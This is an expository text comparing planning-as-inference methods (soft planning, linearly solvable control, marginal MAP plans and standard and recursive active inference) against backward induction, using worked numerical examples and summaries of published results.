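Minimax planning assumes that every chance event has the worst possible outcome for the agent, which suits a game against a hostile opponent. Minimax planning picks BRANCH here because the agent sees whether it is in L or R before it acts again. In a game like backgammon, one can set λ near zero for the dice and at minus infinity for the opponent's moves.

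Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give a single objective with the same two parameters, and its variational form makes λ easier to interpret. The agent may believe in altered transition probabilities, but incurs a penalty of 1/λ for each unit of KL divergence from the true ones. Believing that GAMBLE is certain to succeed requires a divergence of 2.3, so the penalty is 2.3 at λ = 1 and 23 at λ = 0.1, which is more than the prize. As λ falls to zero, the penalty becomes infinite, so the agent has to accept the true dynamics and no other constraint is needed to hold them fixed.

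The trajectory posterior has α = 1/λ, where λ is the number that multiplies the rewards. Backward induction needs both parameters near zero, but lowering either one raises the other, so adjusting λ could not make the posterior match backward induction. When α is near zero and λ can vary separately, BRANCH is preferred for every λ below about 0.22, including all negative values. In a deterministic problem, λ has no effect of its own, so a larger reward scale helps because it only lowers α.

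The curve is also a boundary. The objective in Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' paper is the exponential utility of the total reward, with −α log π(a | s) added to the reward for every action taken. For one decision, maximising it means maximising

Σ π(a)¹⁻ᵅᶫ × exp( λQ(a) ), where the exponent is 1 minus α times λ

for positive λ. If αλ is below 1, the best π is the soft policy. If αλ equals 1, the exponent is zero, so every policy that gives each action some probability scores the same. Above 1 the score has no upper limit, because the agent can raise it indefinitely by making some action ever rarer. The trajectory posterior therefore sits at the point where this objective stops distinguishing between policies. One can still obtain its policy as the limit from below, or directly from Bayes' rule.

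An agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal where it belongs in the table. If it takes one of two actions 73% of the time, the rewards could differ by 1 with α = 1, or by 10 with α = 10. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) extends this to whole decision trees. One can assign any new finite, non-zero temperatures and adjust the rewards to keep every probability the same. Even a cautious agent facing a hostile environment has an equivalent in which the agent favours harmful actions and expects the environment to rescue it. To infer an agent's attitude to risk, an observer has to know its rewards.

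### When control itself costs KL divergence

The optimism of the trajectory posterior is correct for linearly solvable MDPs, a family of problems that Todorov introduced in papers from 2006 to 2009. Kappen, Gómez and Opper presented a closely related treatment as inference in a graphical model in 2012. Without control, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s), its passive dynamics. The agent chooses the next-state probabilities u(s′ | s) directly instead of picking from a list of actions, and its reward is reduced by α times their KL divergence from the passive ones. The agent cannot produce a transition that the passive dynamics rule out.

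The value of a state is then

V(s, t) = the maximum over u of { Σ u(s′ | s) × [ R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1) ] − α D(u ‖ p) }

By the identity that described the agent's imagined luck in the trajectory posterior, this maximum is

V(s, t) = α log Σ p(s′ | s) × exp( [ R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1) ]/α )

Setting z(s, t) = exp( V(s, t)/α ) gets rid of the logarithm:

z(s, t) = Σ p(s′ | s) × exp( R(s′)/α ) × z(s′, t + 1)

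with z(s, n) = 1. This backward equation is linear. It contains no maximum, and the best control follows immediately:

u(s′ | s, t) = p(s′ | s) × exp( R(s′)/α ) × z(s′, t + 1) / z(s, t)

This is the posterior of the passive dynamics given success at every step. Bayes' rule gives the exact optimum at any positive α, without taking α to zero, because α is part of the problem's cost function. In the two-parameter recursion, this is again the case α = 1/λ. Here the agent can improve its odds by accepting a KL penalty, which it can't do in an ordinary MDP. If a penalty of 2.3 did guarantee the prize of 20, GAMBLE would be an excellent choice.

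Suppose a cart drifts one place left or right with equal probability at each of two steps. It earns a reward of 3 if it ends two places to the right, and α is 1. After one step to the right, z is ½e³ + ½, or 10.5. After one step to the left, the reward is out of reach, so z is 1. At the start, z is the average of the two, 5.8, so the value is log 5.8, or 1.75. Under the best control, the cart moves right with probability 0.91 and, if it does, moves right again with probability 0.95. It reaches the reward 87% of the time, compared with 25% without control. The optimal behaviour here is random, because forcing the cart to succeed every time would incur a penalty of log 4, or 1.39, and reduce the value to 1.61.

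Linearity also helps with computation. If the passive dynamics and rewards stay the same over time, each backward step multiplies z by the same matrix, so repeated squaring can shorten the chain of steps, as it does when there is chance but no choice. One can also estimate z without a backward pass, since it equals the average of exp(total reward/α) over runs of the uncontrolled system. This works well only if uncontrolled runs succeed reasonably often. If success required the cart to drift right twenty times in a row, about one run in a million would succeed.

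These advantages hold only for a narrow class of problems. The agent must be able to shift probability freely between the states that the passive dynamics allow, and the cost must have exactly this form. The SAFE, BRANCH and GAMBLE problem is outside this class because the agent cannot change the odds after choosing GAMBLE.

### Text generated one token at a time

The two approaches also agree for language models, but for a different reason. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the action fully determines the next state, and inference cannot overestimate the probability of a lucky transition.

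Developers often train such a model to produce text x with a high reward r(x), while penalising its KL divergence from the original model π₀. The best distribution over complete texts is

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x)/α ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/α) as the likelihood, up to a constant factor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley drew attention to this reading in 2022. If the original model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and a good answer earns a reward of 1 while others earn 0, the trained model should give good answers 2.7% of the time at α = 1 and 99.6% at α = 0.1. Without the penalty the optimum may put all its probability on a single highest-scoring text, so removing it changes the task.

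Computing next-token probabilities from this posterior again requires the soft backward recursion, with the original model as the default policy. The value of an unfinished text depends on all its possible continuations, which are too many to list, so training only approximates the posterior.

Many newer systems also run programs, search the web or talk to people, and the replies make outcomes random again. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) states that, for these agents too, conditioning on success gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In general, this holds only if the agent's actions determine the replies. For instance, in the running example, conditioning on success starting from random actions favours GAMBLE, while the optimal policy under a KL penalty with α = 1 favours BRANCH.

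Their analysis of training methods does distinguish these attitudes to risk. GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, is risk-neutral. Methods that learn only from how attempts rank, including their own, are risk-seeking to a limited degree. In their method, the fraction of attempts kept controls how risk-seeking it is.

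## Choosing a fixed sequence of actions, and standard active inference

Backward induction and soft planning both produce a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. In much of the literature on planning as inference, the goal is instead a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. Wu and Khardon (2022) consider only plans in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* and remark that this covers most earlier work.

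A fixed sequence of actions is attractive because it is much smaller than a policy. A plan for 40 steps is a list of 40 actions. If 50 yes-or-no variables describe the world, a policy must have an entry for each of about 10¹⁵ states at every step.

### The most probable trajectory and the best sequence

There are two common ways to get a plan from the trajectory posterior. One takes the single most probable trajectory, states and actions together, and reads off its actions. The other takes the most probable sequence of actions, after adding up all the sequences of states that could accompany it. This is called marginal MAP inference, where MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the peak of a posterior. If all actions are equally likely beforehand and λ multiplies the rewards, the two methods choose the plans that maximise

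- most probable trajectory: the maximum over states of P(states | plan) × exp(λ × total reward)
- best sequence: the sum over states of P(states | plan) × exp(λ × total reward)

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues classify Attias's 2003 method as finding the most probable trajectory. But Verma and Rao (2006), in *Planning and Acting in Uncertain Environments using Probabilistic Inference*, describe it as looking for the best sequence of actions, which it finds only approximately, and propose the most probable trajectory as their own alternative. Toussaint and Storkey draw the same distinction between the two papers.

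The most probable trajectory is easy to compute. One replaces both sums in the backward recursion for conditioning on success with maxima. Verma and Rao also found it natural, since people often picture one specific course of events when they plan. But it makes the agent count on luck. In the running example, the best trajectories have these log-weights:

- SAFE: 6λ
- BRANCH: 10λ − log 2
- GAMBLE: 20λ − log 10

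With λ = 1 these are 6, 9.3 and 17.7, so the agent chooses GAMBLE. It chooses SAFE if λ is below about 0.164 and GAMBLE if λ is above that. It does not choose BRANCH for any value of λ.

The method can also choose the worse action even when success is all or nothing. Suppose one action reaches the goal by any of ten routes, each with probability 0.09, and another reaches it by a single route with probability 0.1. The most probable successful trajectory uses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

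Choosing the best sequence avoids this because it adds up the ten routes. With exponentiated rewards, this method is still risk-seeking. In the running example, it ranks the first actions in the same order as the trajectory posterior, because l and r are equally good in every plan, so adding up the plans for each first action only doubles that action's weight.

Wu and Khardon remove the risk-seeking by making the probability of a "yes" proportional to reward, as Toussaint and Storkey did, so that it measures the expected total reward. If all plans are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

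p(plan | yes) = p(yes | plan) × a constant

so the most probable plan given "yes" is also the plan with the highest expected reward. In the running example that is a SAFE plan, because no plan that starts with BRANCH is worth more than 5.

SAFE would be the best choice if the agent couldn't tell L from R. Its problem would then be conformant planning, the search for a plan that reaches a goal without sensing anything on the way. Lee formulates conformant planning as marginal MAP inference in *Compiling Probabilistic Conformant Planning into Mixed Dynamic Bayesian Network*.

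The restriction to plans can also make the problem harder. Backward induction can choose the best action separately for each state, but a plan must use the same action in every state the agent might be in at a given time. According to Verma and Rao, finding the exact best sequence is NP-complete, which means no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. For an MDP small enough to list its states, the best policy is therefore better and easier to find.

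Approximate methods are useful mainly when the states can't be listed. *From Stochastic Planning to Marginal MAP* (Cui, Marinescu and Khardon) analyses one such planner, SOGBOFA, as a specialised inference algorithm. In Wu and Khardon's experiments on six domains from a planning competition, SOGBOFA beat a method that used similar approximations to compute the posterior over actions given success. The two searches would agree if the calculations were exact, so the approximation can matter as much as the objective.

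### Why replanning does not repair the first choice

In practice, few agents carry out a whole plan without observing the state along the way. Wu and Khardon's planners look up to nine steps ahead, take one action, observe the new state and plan again. If the planning is exact, replanning can't lower the expected reward, because the rest of the old plan is always among the new candidates.

Replanning often helps a great deal. Verma and Rao simulated a robot in an office where it could slip into a neighbouring cell on each move. The number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the noise when it completed its whole plan before checking where it was, but much more slowly when it replanned whenever it landed in an unexpected cell. Slips in such a maze are usually easy to correct, and the shortest route is a good choice whether or not the robot expects to correct them.

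In the running example, replanning achieves nothing. The agent takes SAFE, arrives in S, plans again and finds that both actions yield 6. It would have chosen correctly in L or R, but it didn't take this into account when it rejected BRANCH. One can split the value of each first action into what the best plan earns and what the agent gains by reacting to the state:

| First action | Best plan | Gain from reacting | Best policy |
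|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| BRANCH | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| GAMBLE | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that plans with fixed sequences ranks first actions by the second column, however often it replans. This ranking is correct if the gain from reacting is the same for every first action. Otherwise the loss can be large. Suppose BRANCH led to one of 100 equally likely states, each with a different correct action out of 100. The best fixed sequence starting with BRANCH would be worth 0.1, so the agent would choose any alternative worth more than that, even though it could get 10 for certain by taking BRANCH and then reacting to the state.

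Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task that exposes this weakness. An agent moves between six locations and has to be at the goal after the last step. A knob starts at its highest setting, where the agent can always reach the goal in one move from any other location, but the correct move depends on the location. At lower settings the choice of move matters less, and at the lowest every move leads to the goal. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 if the knob is at the highest setting and 0.33 otherwise. Whenever the agent turns the knob or acts while at the goal, it lands in a random other location.

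In tests, a version of SOGBOFA that replanned at every step spent its first five actions turning the knob down and earned 0.33. A planner that took its later reactions into account left the knob alone, looked at its location before the last move and earned 1. The SOGBOFA agent could also see its location before the last move, so it gave up two-thirds of the reward to avoid a difficulty it would never have faced. An agent that followed the most probable trajectory averaged about 0.13.

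### Where a plan is enough

When the dynamics are deterministic, an agent can predict the result of every action, so the best fixed plan does as well as the best policy. Kappen (2010) defines deterministic optimal control as a search for the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost. The most probable trajectory also gives the best plan, because every possible trajectory has probability 1 given its plan, so only the reward determines which is most probable.

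**Linear dynamics with quadratic costs.** In this case chance matters, but it doesn't affect the best first action. Suppose an agent at position x₀ gives two pushes, u₀ and u₁, and random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² is added after each:

x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + noise, and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + noise

The total cost is u₀² + u₁² + x₂², so the agent wants to end near zero without pushing hard. At the last decision, the expected cost still to come is

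u₁² + (x₁ + u₁)² + σ²

This is lowest at u₁ = −x₁/2, where it equals x₁²/2 + σ². Going back one step, the expected cost is

u₀² + ½(x₀ + u₀)² + 1.5σ²

which is lowest at u₀ = −x₀/3. The variance only adds a constant, so the best push would be the same if there were no noise. This property is called certainty equivalence, and it holds for any number of steps and in any number of dimensions.

If the agent starts at 3, for example, the best fixed plan is to push by −1 twice. With σ² = 4, following this plan without reacting to x₁ has an average cost of 11. An agent that observes x₁ and then chooses u₁ = −x₁/2 also starts with −1, but its average cost is 9. Reacting to x₁ lowers the average cost by 2 whatever the first push is, so it doesn't change which first push is best. An agent that makes a fixed plan but replans after observing x₁ therefore also has an average cost of 9.

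Certainty equivalence fails if larger pushes cause more noise, as in a control problem that Toussaint and Storkey used, because the first push then affects how much the agent will have to correct later, and the saving is no longer constant. It also depends on averaging costs before exponentiating. An agent at x₁ = 2 that maximises the average of exp(−cost) makes a final push of −0.2 instead of −1, because it counts on the noise to carry it towards zero. The most probable trajectory has the same final push, because the noise is Gaussian.

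### Active inference

Active inference also chooses between plans, but scores them differently. It grew out of the free energy principle, a theory of the brain and other living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Researchers use it to model behaviour in neuroscience and psychiatry and to control robots. An active inference agent has a model of its environment, uses observations to infer the current state, then chooses actions that should lead to the states it prefers. If it can see the state and knows the transition probabilities, it only has to plan.

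The agent's preferences are represented by a probability distribution C over states. Da Costa and colleagues relate C to reward in the usual exponential way, with C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where β is the preference scale. The preferred probability of a sequence of states is the product of the preferred probabilities of its states, so it depends on their total reward.

For each plan, the agent computes Q(states | plan), the distribution of future states that the plan would produce under the true transition probabilities. The plan's expected free energy is the KL divergence of this prediction from the preferences:

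G(plan) = D( Q(states | plan) ‖ C )

The agent prefers plans with low G. When states are hidden there is a second term, for ambiguous observations, but here it is zero. The divergence splits into two parts:

G(plan) = E[ −log C(states) ] − H( Q(states | plan) )

The first part is the expected surprise (in the information-theoretic sense), which is high when the plan is likely to lead to states that C makes improbable. The second is the entropy of the predicted states, and higher entropy lowers G. With preferences of this form, the expected surprise is −β times the expected total reward, plus a constant.

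Standard active inference averages the reward over chance without exponentiating it first, so a one-in-ten chance of 20 counts as 2. This avoids the optimism of the trajectory posterior, but the entropy term biases the agent towards unpredictable states. The agent gets this entropy bonus even when it has no options left, although Da Costa and colleagues describe the term as keeping options open. GAMBLE, for example, has an entropy of 0.33, even though nothing the agent does afterwards makes any difference.

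### How the standard scheme chooses

In the standard scheme, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). It then adds up the probabilities of all plans that share a first action:

Q(a) ∝ Σ exp( −G(plan) ), summed over plans that start with a

The agent takes the first action with the highest total, observes the new state and repeats the calculation with the steps that remain.

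In the running example, each first action belongs to two plans. A SAFE plan has an expected reward of 6 and no entropy. A BRANCH plan has an expected reward of 5 and an entropy of log 2, because the middle state is equally likely to be L or R and determines the final state. Leaving out the constant they share, the total weights are

- SAFE: 2 × exp(6β)
- BRANCH: 2 × exp(5β + log 2) = 4 × exp(5β)
- GAMBLE: 2 × exp(2β + 0.33), or about 2.8 × exp(2β)

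SAFE therefore beats BRANCH once exp(β) is greater than 2, which means β above ln 2, or about 0.69. These are the probabilities of the first actions:

| β | SAFE | BRANCH | GAMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 50.5% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 56.8% | 41.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

For small β the agent correctly chooses BRANCH, but only because it adds a bonus for not knowing where it will end up. It still values BRANCH at 5. A higher β gives reward more weight, so the agent switches to the worse action.

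A common shortcut also changes the size of this bonus. Comparing whole sequences of states takes a lot of computation, so many implementations add up a separate divergence for each time step. This sum ignores the dependence between the middle and final states, so each BRANCH plan gets the log 2 bonus twice. SAFE then wins only when β is above ln 4, or about 1.39.

### The limit of large β

Da Costa and colleagues ask when this scheme maximises reward. Their Lemma 14 shows that, as β goes to infinity, any plan that minimises G also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the one with the most entropy has the lowest G. This is because the reward term grows in proportion to β, while the entropy of n future states is at most n times the logarithm of the number of states. If the best plan's expected reward is higher than every other plan's by at least δ, it has the lowest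 G whenever βδ is greater than this limit.

Their explanation of the lemma in words is less accurate. They say that the chosen plan puts the most probability on the states with the highest reward. In the running example, only GAMBLE can reach the highest reward, 20, yet G is lowest for SAFE. The formula ranks plans by average reward, so the plan it ranks first can differ from the one they describe when no plan is certain to reach the best state.

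By Theorem 15, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal in this limit when the horizon is 1. This follows from the lemma, because a one-step plan is a single action, with no later state to react to. Da Costa and colleagues say that the scheme is not Bellman-optimal for longer horizons. The running example shows that it can fail, since with two steps and a large β the agent takes SAFE and gets 6 instead of 10.

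They attribute this to the scheme adding up all future plans, including those the agent would not go on to follow, whereas backward induction considers only the best later actions in each state the agent might meet. This explanation combines two differences. The scheme sums over plans instead of taking the best one, and it fixes later actions in advance instead of choosing them in each state. Only the second difference matters in the limit of large β. By the bounds already used for soft planning, adding up M plans raises the log-weight of a first action by at most log M above that of its best plan. The number of plans doesn't depend on β, while the gap in G between plans with different expected rewards grows in proportion to it. As β grows, the best plan therefore dominates the sum, and the agent behaves as if it had picked that plan. In the running example, the sum doesn't affect the choice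 even when β is small, because it doubles the weight of every first action. An agent that picked the plan with the lowest G would also switch to SAFE at ln 2.

The scheme still fails to react, because it never evaluates BRANCH followed by whichever action matches the state. Da Costa and colleagues' own remedy is a recursive scheme that chooses later actions separately in each state.

The sum can cause mistakes when β is finite. In an example from Verma and Rao, the first action is either A or B. After A, one second action always reaches the goal and the other never does. After B, either second action reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Conditioning on success with random actions gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 1.8, so it favours B, although A can lead to success every time. If reaching the goal is worth 1, standard active inference also favours B when β is below about 10.2, partly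 because of the sum and partly because of the entropy bonus. Above that, it chooses A, because here the best plan is as good as the best policy.

The claim that the standard scheme is optimal for a horizon of 1 "but not beyond" is therefore too broad. If the dynamics are deterministic, each plan leads to one sequence of states, the entropy is zero, and

exp( −G(plan) ) ∝ exp( β × total reward )

For large β, the first action with the greatest weight always belongs to a plan with the highest total reward. No policy can do better than that plan, so the agent collects the maximum reward at any finite horizon. It is even Bellman-optimal if it repeats the calculation in whatever state it finds itself. With N actions and n steps left, it is enough that

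β × (the gap in total reward) > (n − 1) × log N

where the gap is between the best plan and the best plan with a suboptimal first action. This is the earlier condition for soft planning, with α = 1/β.

Deterministic dynamics are sufficient but not necessary. In the linear-quadratic problem, the noise adds the same entropy to every plan. Summing over the plans that share a first push means integrating over the second push, which multiplies the weight of every first push by the same factor. Scoring plans by β times expected cost and this entropy therefore makes −x₀/3 the most probable first push for every positive β, and backward induction gives the same push.

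## Recursive active inference and its match with backward induction

An agent that scores fixed plans rejects BRANCH because it never considers choosing l or r after seeing where it is. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) fixes this by changing active inference so that the agent scores single actions. Each action's score depends on what the agent would do next in each state that might follow.

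The term "sophisticated" comes from game theory, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about what other players believe. Here the agent has beliefs about what it will believe after its next observation. When it can see the state, this means predicting its own later choices, as Strotz's sophisticated chooser does.

### The recursion

At the last decision, the expected free energy of an action is the divergence of the next state's distribution from the preferences C. At earlier decisions, the agent adds the average of what remains, assuming that it will go on to minimise expected free energy in whatever state it reaches:

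G(s, a, t) = D( P(· | s, a) ‖ C ) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × G\*(s′, t + 1)

G\*(s, t) = the minimum of G(s, a, t) over all actions a

Here P(· | s, a) is the whole distribution over next states, and G\*(s, n) = 0. The recursion minimises over actions in each next state before averaging over those states, so the agent can plan to take action l in state L and action r in state R.

Da Costa and colleagues analyse this version. The original averages G over the later actions instead of taking the minimum. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−G), so the agent expects to make some mistakes later. As β grows, the expected mistakes disappear, and the two versions then differ only in how they treat ties.

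### How it turns into backward induction

With the same preferences as in the standard scheme, the divergence in the first line again splits into reward and entropy:

D( P(· | s, a) ‖ C ) = −β Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s′) − H(s, a) + log Z

where H(s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The agent pays log Z once per step whatever it does, so this term can't affect any choice. Dropping it, dividing by −β and writing J for the result gives

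J(s, a, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + J\*(s′, t + 1) ] + H(s, a)/β

J\*(s, t) = the maximum of J(s, a, t) over all actions a

Apart from the last term in the first line, this is backward induction. At any β, the full recursion is backward induction for a slightly different problem, in which each action earns a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of the next state. The bonus vanishes as β goes to infinity.

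In the running example, the first actions have these values:

- SAFE: 6
- BRANCH: 10 + 0.69/β
- GAMBLE: 2 + 0.33/β

The agent chooses BRANCH at every positive β. The standard scheme switched to SAFE once β passed 0.69.

Theorem 16 of Da Costa and colleagues states the general result: in the limit of large β, the recursive scheme is Bellman-optimal for any finite horizon. An induction like the one for soft planning shows how large β has to be. If no action can lead to more than m different states, each step adds a bonus of at most (log m)/β, so the agent picks a reward-maximising action at time t whenever

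β × (the gap between the best action and the next best) > (n − t) × log m

The agent has to minimise expected free energy with β finite before β is taken to infinity. If β is infinite from the start, C gives zero probability to every state except the one worth 20. All three first actions then have infinite expected free energy, so the agent can't rank them.

### How the agent breaks ties

Theorem 16 also covers ties. As in the standard scheme, the agent prefers the option with the greatest entropy of future states, however large β is. (One line of the printed proof gives the entropy the wrong sign, which would reverse this preference, but the lines after it have the right one.)

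Suppose SAFE gave a reward of 10 instead of 6. SAFE and BRANCH would then both yield 10 for certain, and the agent would choose BRANCH because it can't predict whether it will pass through L or R. In the original version, the weight for BRANCH would be exp(log 2) = 2 times the weight for SAFE, so for large β the agent would choose BRANCH with a probability of only two-thirds and SAFE with a probability of one-third.

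The rule can even favour the action that leaves fewer options. Suppose one action leads to a corridor with ten doors, each with a reward of 5 behind it, and another leads to a coin toss that gives a reward of 5 on either side. The agent knows where each door leads, so only the coin toss gets an entropy bonus, and the agent prefers it.

### Disagreement at finite β

When β is finite, the entropy bonus can outweigh reward even with a single decision. Suppose one action leads for certain to a state worth 1, and another leads with equal probability to one of two states worth 0.9 each. The values are 1 and 0.9 + 0.69/β, so the agent prefers the second action whenever β is below about 6.9. The two states might differ only in whether a coin on the table shows heads or tails, in which case the agent gives up a tenth of its reward to make the coin's outcome uncertain.

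The bonus also adds up over a route. If one route has 100 such coin tosses and ends with a reward of 0.9, and another of the same length has none and ends with a reward of 1, the agent takes the first route for any β below about 693.

Soft planning has an entropy bonus too, but it rewards randomness in the agent's own choices. The difference shows up in the earlier problem in which state A has one action worth 10 and 99 worth nothing, while in state B all 100 actions are worth 9. If each action has a certain result, there is no uncertainty about the next state, so the recursive scheme values A at 10 and B at 9. Even the original version, which allows for its own mistakes, values A at 9.96 when β is 1. These are the preferred first actions:

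| Problem | Backward induction | Soft planning, α = 1 | Recursive active inference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1, or two equally likely states worth 0.9 | Sure 1 | Sure 1 | Two states |
| State A or state B | A | B | A |
| SAFE, BRANCH or GAMBLE | BRANCH | BRANCH | BRANCH |

The two bonuses can be separated. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds a factor that favours actions with unpredictable next states and uses a separate correction to cancel the reward for random actions.

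### A shortcut that the recursion does not optimise

The recursion does not find the policy that scores best under the common shortcut, which adds up a separate divergence for each time step.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to L or R, and in either state it can go on to X, worth 1, or Y, worth 0.9. With β = 1, the recursion picks X in both states, since there is no uncertainty left once the agent knows where it is. Leaving out terms that every policy shares, this scores 1 on the summed objective. Going to X from L and to Y from R scores more, because before the toss the final state is equally likely to be X or Y:

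½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 + log 2 = 1.64

Expected reward is linear in the distribution of states, so the agent can improve its choice in L without knowing what it would do in R. Entropy is not linear, so whether Y is a good choice in R depends on what the agent would have done in L. The variance penalty created the same difficulty. In this example, the mixed policy is better under the summed objective for every β below about 13.9.

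Among deterministic policies, the recursion does minimise the divergence of the distribution over whole paths, because that divergence splits into a separate term for each step. For large β the distinction matters only for ties, since the entropies are bounded and the reward term isn't.

### Simulations

Friston and colleagues first tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms held a reward and the other a foot shock, and a cue in the lower arm showed which one held the reward with 95% reliability. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. A rat that planned both moves went to the cue first until trial 16, when it started going straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less sure of itself but switched sooner, at trial 10.

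They then made the cue mildly unpleasant. The rat that planned two moves still visited it and switched at trial 12. The other rat stayed in the centre throughout and learned nothing.

This shows the benefit of looking further ahead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The "unsophisticated" rat planned one move instead of two, so we can't tell how a rat that scored fixed two-move plans would have done. Nuijten and colleagues did compare fixed plans with the recursive scheme. In their own T-maze, where the result of each move was certain, both succeeded in all 200 episodes. In their maze with random transitions, where the agent had to react to where it landed, the recursive scheme succeeded 94% of the time and fixed plans 61%. The recursive agent always looked at the cue first, while the agent with fixed plans did so in 66% of episodes.

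The second set of simulations in *Sophisticated Inference* used an 8 × 8 grid in which some squares gave mild shocks. The rat knew where the shocks were and preferred squares closer to a target in the centre. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck beside a barrier of shock squares near the target. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest route, which was eight moves long, even though some of those moves led away from the target. It didn't need to plan all eight moves ahead because it already preferred squares closer to the target.

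In the remaining runs, the rat didn't know where the shocks were. With no target, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves, whereas a rat with no interest in information returned to its starting square and stayed there. With the target restored, the rat learned enough in four attempts to plan the shortest route.

### The cost of looking ahead

A full search tree for the grid would contain about 10¹⁰ paths for four moves and 10¹⁵ for six. Friston and colleagues cut this to several hundred by abandoning any branch whose probability fell below 1/16, and planning took a few hundred milliseconds. The same threshold can lead to worse plans in other problems. If BRANCH led to one of 100 equally likely states, each would have a probability of 1/100, so the agent would not search beyond any of them and would miss the reward of 10.

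The search tree is unnecessary when the agent can list the states. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On efficient computation in active inference*, start from the last decision and fill in a table of expected free energies, one for each state and action at each time. Their formulas give these costs for a grid with 100 states, 4 actions and 30 steps:

| Method | Cost grows with | Size of the job |
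|---|---|---|
| Scoring every fixed plan | states × actionsⁿ | about 10²⁰ |
| Full search tree | (states × actions)ⁿ | about 10⁷⁸ |
| Table, filled in backwards | states × actions × n | 12,000 |

The paper gives 10¹⁸, 10⁶⁸ and 10³, which don't follow from its formulas. The last row counts table entries. If any action could lead to any state, the computation would be 100 times larger, the same as for ordinary backward induction.

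Paul and colleagues tested the table method on grids of 100, 400 and 900 squares, some with 25% noise in both movement and observation. The agents had to learn how their moves worked. With a fixed goal, the method did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard algorithm that learns a model and trains on experience simulated with it. When the goal moved every ten episodes, the method did better than Dyna-Q. In the early episodes it was slower than an agent moving at random, because it was still exploring.

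The advantage with moving goals probably has little to do with free energy. The agent could put the new goal into its preferences and recompute the table, but backward induction on the same learned model could do this too. The experiments did not include that comparison. The preferences put all their probability on the goal. Taken literally, this makes the divergence infinite for any action that might miss the goal, so a noisy grid requires replacing the zeros with small positive probabilities, whose size then serves the same function as β.

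The same paper also tests a method that needs less computation, in which the agent learns preferences that reflect how promising each state is and then looks only one step ahead. The learning rule comes from Todorov's linearly solvable problems, where the quantity z measures how promising a state is. The agent improved with practice but performed worse than the table.

Other researchers keep the tree and search it selectively. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), which Da Costa and colleagues list among these methods, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms that extend the tree gradually, mostly along branches that have looked good so far. It also sets out the recursion above and notes that this recursion is closely related to dynamic programming. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) uses expected free energy to estimate what lies beyond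 the ends of the branches, so the agent can plan further ahead than with an exact search.

A selective search is most useful when a table of states is inadequate. This includes problems in which the agent values information, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that dynamic programming over states does not apply to these problems.

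### What the match depends on

Theorem 16 shows that active inference can choose later actions separately in each state, and that nothing built into it then prevents it from maximising reward. The theorem is weaker evidence that maximising reward is a natural consequence of minimising free energy, because its preferences are exponentiated rewards, which outweigh everything else as β goes to infinity. The agent would still maximise reward in that limit if the entropy in the recursion were replaced by any other bounded quantity, including the entropy with its sign reversed.

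The limit is unnecessary if the preferences can be chosen freely. If the description of a state includes the previous state and action, one can replace each reward R(s′) with R(s′) − H(s, a)/β before exponentiating. The entropy terms then cancel, and the agent maximises the original reward at every β. In the one-step example with β = 1, this lowers the reward of each of the two states worth 0.9 to 0.21. Such preferences are hard to defend as a description of what the agent wants, because they change whenever the transition probabilities do.

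An advocate of active inference can reply that reward maximisation is the wrong standard. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of only maximising reward. Much of that behaviour makes sense when there is something to learn, and seeking information can increase reward in the long run. But this evidence gives little support to the entropy bonus in a fully known MDP, where the agent gives up reward for unpredictable outcomes that teach it nothing about how the world works.

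## Planning as a separate kind of inference, and inference over policies

Recursive active inference makes the same choices as backward induction when its preferences are sharp enough to outweigh its bonus for unpredictable states. Two other approaches have no such bonus. The first uses the same probabilistic model as conditioning on success but calculates a different quantity from it. The second treats the policy itself as the unknown to be inferred.

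### One energy term, several entropy terms

A trajectory τ has the same weight f(τ) whether we condition on success, find the most probable trajectory, or find the best fixed sequence of actions. This weight is the product of the trajectory's transition probabilities and exp(λ × total reward).

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that each of these methods solves the same kind of maximisation problem, and that planning does too. They start from a standard identity:

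log Σ f(τ) = the maximum over q of { E[ log f(τ) ] + H(q) }

Here q is any distribution over trajectories, and E is the expectation under q. The first term, with its sign reversed, is the energy, which contains the transition probabilities and the rewards. The kinds of inference differ only in the entropy term. Keeping the full entropy gives marginal inference, whose best q is the trajectory posterior. Dropping the entropy gives MAP inference, because the best q then puts all its probability on the trajectory with the largest weight.

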